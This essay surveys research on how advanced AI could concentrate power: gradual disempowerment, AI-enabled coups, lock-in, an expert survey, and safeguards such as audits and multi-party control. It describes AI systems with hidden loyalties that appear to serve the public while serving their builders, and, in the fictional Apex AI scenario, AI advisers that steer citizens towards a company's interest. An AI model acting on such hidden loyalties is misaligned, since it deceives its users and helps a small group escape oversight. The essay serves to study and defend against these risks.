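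### When rulers no longer need the public

The selfish ruler in McGuire and Olson's model paid for roads and courts because productive subjects paid more tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole of society, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests only because they couldn't function without people. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted.

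Nobody has to plan this. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better will lose customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that gain from automation to spend some of their profits on persuading governments and the public to accept more automation, which would raise their profits further.

Elections might continue throughout. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America in which the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide what to invest in and shape what people believe.

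Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They point out that a government could tax the owners of robots heavily without discouraging anyone from working, so redistribution should become easier as long as voters keep control. They also argue that people whose labour nobody needs can still have power because they can do damage. A society that wants to stay democratic may need to make a deliberate effort, just as people who wanted to stay fit had to start going to the gym when machines took over heavy work. But the power to do damage is an uncomfortable basis for democracy. If ordinary people could threaten the owners with biological weapons, some of them might use those weapons, and the threat would give the owners a strong excuse to disarm everyone.

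### Seizing power with AI

A coup usually needs soldiers to obey, officials to run the government and workers to stay at their jobs, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do all their work, so that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

They describe three conditions that would make this more likely. Armies and governments might replace their staff with AI systems that obey a single leader. Someone might secretly build systems that serve the builder's interests while appearing to serve the public. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. All three conditions require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and the first two also require important institutions to depend on it.

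A lead of a few months could bring about the last condition. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the small gap between the leading companies would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The government might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI.

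In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The figure combines Torges's gut estimates with a simple model that uses more detailed gut estimates, so it is better evidence of one specialist's concern than of the true risk.

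Most of that risk involves a head of government. Torges's two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company's leader acts without a head of government total only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could notice the danger and stop it. So the few people who ended up in control might not be the owners described in the argument for concentration.

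### Keeping everyone else in the dark

Most people would lose from this, so they would have good reason to organise against it. 80,000 Hours lists several things that could stop them. Companies and governments might develop AI in secret. Events might move too fast to follow for anyone without the best AI systems. People might also come to depend on AI advisers that favoured the companies that built them, even if nobody intended that.

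A group with better AI could also run a separate campaign to persuade each member of a legislature, with arguments and offers of help tailored to that member. In step 3 of the argument for concentration, being able to reach every decision-maker one by one is an advantage, but it would be just as much of an advantage to someone trying to take over. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of persuasion the least studied of the mechanisms, and nobody knows how well it would work on people who expected it.

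The mechanisms can also strengthen one another, as 80,000 Hours illustrates with a fictional company called Apex AI. When Apex gets ahead in AI research, the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give them 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's AI systems, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse if the merger fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

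Apex's wealth gets it a place in government. That place gives it control over information, which protects its wealth. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to.

### Why it might not end

Most tyrannies have eventually ended. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the dictators in a dataset by the political scientist Milan Svolik were removed by insiders in their own regimes. Other dictators have died in office, lost wars or faced strikes and uprisings they couldn't suppress.

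AI could protect a ruler against all of these threats. Strikes would achieve nothing if machines did the work. A ruler who replaced ministers and bodyguards with obedient AI would have no insiders left to fear. Rulers would still die, but AI systems could keep enforcing their wishes. If one group controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign power left to defeat it.

Researchers call this lock-in, a situation that nobody can realistically reverse for a very long time. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 20 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.1 per cent, the average would rise to 1,000 years.

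If a few people hold all the power, they can be persuaded to adopt a good policy, but nobody else can restore it once they abandon it. Suppose that 500 owners hold all the power, and somebody convinces them to share the income from their automated factories with everyone else. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that they or their heirs will stop. If voters could restore the policy, and had a 10 per cent chance of doing so in any year, it would be in force about 91 per cent of the time in the long run (0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)). If only the owners could restore it, and the chance was 0.1 per cent a year, it would be in force about 9 per cent of the time. Owners who are easy to persuade don't solve this problem, because someone else may persuade them to stop sharing.

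The group might also shrink. Any 250 owners who could overpower the other 250 would gain by taking their property, and the winners could then do the same to one another. If Forethought is right that most of the benefit of having more powerholders comes from the first few thousand, a shrinking group would make a bad outcome much more likely.

The timing of a bargain therefore matters. While owners still need workers, customers and courts, other people can insist on taxes and laws that the owners can't cancel. Once the owners need nobody else, any agreement depends entirely on their goodwill.

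### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

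Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy within five years. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

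| | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without further precautions | 95% interval | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

On average, the experts considered concentrated power about as dangerous as the race it is supposed to end. The difference between 18.0 and 16.6 per cent is too small to be meaningful. They thought practical precautions would reduce the danger from racing somewhat more than the danger from concentrated power, although each expert may have imagined different precautions. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to choose three top concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, making it the second most common choice after weapons and cyberattacks.

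These figures don't measure the chance that a tiny group will rule the world, because the study counts any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that makes society more unequal as power centralisation. Its financial threshold for catastrophe, $100 billion, is also fairly low, at about 0.02 per cent of the world's personal wealth. The study covers only five years, so it leaves out most of the harm that lock-in would do.

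The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. About 79 per cent of the participants came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues add that the experts disagreed especially widely about the chance of catastrophe from risks with no historical base rate, such as power centralisation.

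### The case for a single power

If racing is as dangerous as concentration, accepting more concentration in return for less racing might be reasonable. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single power could also end great-power war and keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Even Cotra, who wants to stop any company from overpowering a government, sees a drawback in keeping several companies at the same level, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

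Life under a single power might be comfortable. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could create enough wealth for people with no political power to live better than today's richest people do, if their rulers allowed it. The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that "secure power probably purifies", meaning that a ruler with nothing to fear would become a better person. No ruler has ever been that secure, so we can't test this claim against history.

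How much concentration is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the AI race is. Suppose a good future has a value of 100, one lost to uncontrolled AI has a value of 0, and a race has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. The race is then worth 80. Suppose also that a single project would halve that risk, but that even if its AI stayed under control, there would be a 30 per cent chance of a tiny group taking permanent control, with a future worth *x*. The project is then worth 0.9 × (70 + 0.3*x*), which is more than 80 only if *x* is above about 63.

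The answer is very different with Gan's figures, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent with three racing labs and about 6 per cent with a single one. The race is then worth 25 and the single project at least 66, even if life under the tiny group is worth nothing. But a common rule for all three labs is just as safe in Gan's model, and it would be worth 94 if it didn't also put a tiny group in control.

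80,000 Hours warns that the struggle to become the single power could also make everyone more reckless. If governments believe that the winner will rule forever, losing will seem almost as bad as extinction. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that feel this way about their rivals take far greater risks. A government that expected to lose might start a war while it still could. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself, and in either case much of the danger would come before anyone had won.

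The winner might not be safe either. If every army and government department used AI from the same supplier, a single hidden flaw could affect them all at once. A world without wars between states could also still be a terrible place to live. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and lost power only when neighbouring Vietnam invaded.

Concentrated power need not end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. In their view, people who hand over important decisions to AI are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. The same reasoning applies when people lose influence to a few owners.

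Suppose one route to catastrophe has four steps: machines replace most workers, a few people control the machines, courts and elections fail, and every later attempt at recovery fails. If each step had a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 13 per cent chance. Other sequences could also lead to disaster, so the total risk would be higher. But the sequence could break down for reasons nobody planned. For example, a would-be dictator who doubted the AI's loyalty might not dare to use it.

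### Keeping the table small and its members removable

Most powerful people have a selfish reason to prevent anyone from taking complete control. If fewer than 25 people seized complete control, at least 476 of 500 owners would lose their power along with everyone else. In this case, the owners' large stakes could also help the public. But 80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to the danger might backfire, because someone who expects others to seize power may try to do it first.

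Several safeguards would let a few people keep negotiating while others could still check or replace them. One is to have independent auditors look for hidden loyalties in AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving these auditors access to the models' inner workings, the training data and ideally the code. Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and have a third party check that the companies do so.

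Audits and tight security slow research, and every outsider with access is another person a spy might recruit. The methods for finding hidden loyalties need much more research, so an audit that finds none might give false reassurance. A president who controlled the legislature could also change the law that the models obeyed.

To stop a few people from keeping the best models to themselves, Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally. This could put dangerous abilities on the market, or force a company to stop using a model in its own research until it was safe to sell. *AI-Enabled Coups* instead proposes making most abilities public but sharing the dangerous ones only with groups such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of more than one branch of government. Access to military abilities would be narrower still, and several public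 bodies would oversee it. Restricting access reduces the risk of misuse, but whoever decides who gets access becomes a powerholder too.

Control of the most dangerous systems could also require several people's consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from more than one supplier. Suppose each of three officials has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an illegal order and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful one. If all three must agree and they decide independently, the chance that an illegal order gets through falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that they block a lawful one rises from 5 per cent to 14 per cent. In a war, blocking a lawful order could lead to many deaths. The protection also disappears if all three owe their jobs to the same leader, as the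 officials at Lushan did.

The same trade-off arises between institutions. Contracts could let governments and AI companies veto each other's most dangerous projects, though this would cause some delay. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would give more countries a say but also create more sites to guard. It also notes that closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. That is a serious drawback if Torges is right that heads of government are the greater danger.

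Wider ownership would deal with the economic problem more directly. Trammell and Patel recommend high, progressive taxes on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They also propose making it easier for small investors to buy into the fastest-growing companies. But taxing capital discourages saving, and in an automated economy this would slow growth more than it does today.

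The owners could also move their investments abroad. If an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, the owner could put all new investment in the other. At a 5 per cent return, the second country would have twice as much of the owner's capital as the first after about a decade. At a 100 per cent return, this would take no more than a year. A tax on capital might therefore need the cooperation of nearly every government, and a country that refused could attract so much investment that the others couldn't bear the economic cost of punishing it. Governments could still tax land, which can't move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't be enough.

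Owning shares doesn't necessarily give people any control. If ten million people own a company through funds and the fund managers cast all the votes, the company's leaders have to please only the managers. To be able to remove those leaders, the small owners would need their own votes and a way to act together, which brings back the free-riding problem that concentrated ownership was supposed to solve.

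*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help someone planning a coup. After that, the people who would need to agree to the safeguards may be able to refuse them.
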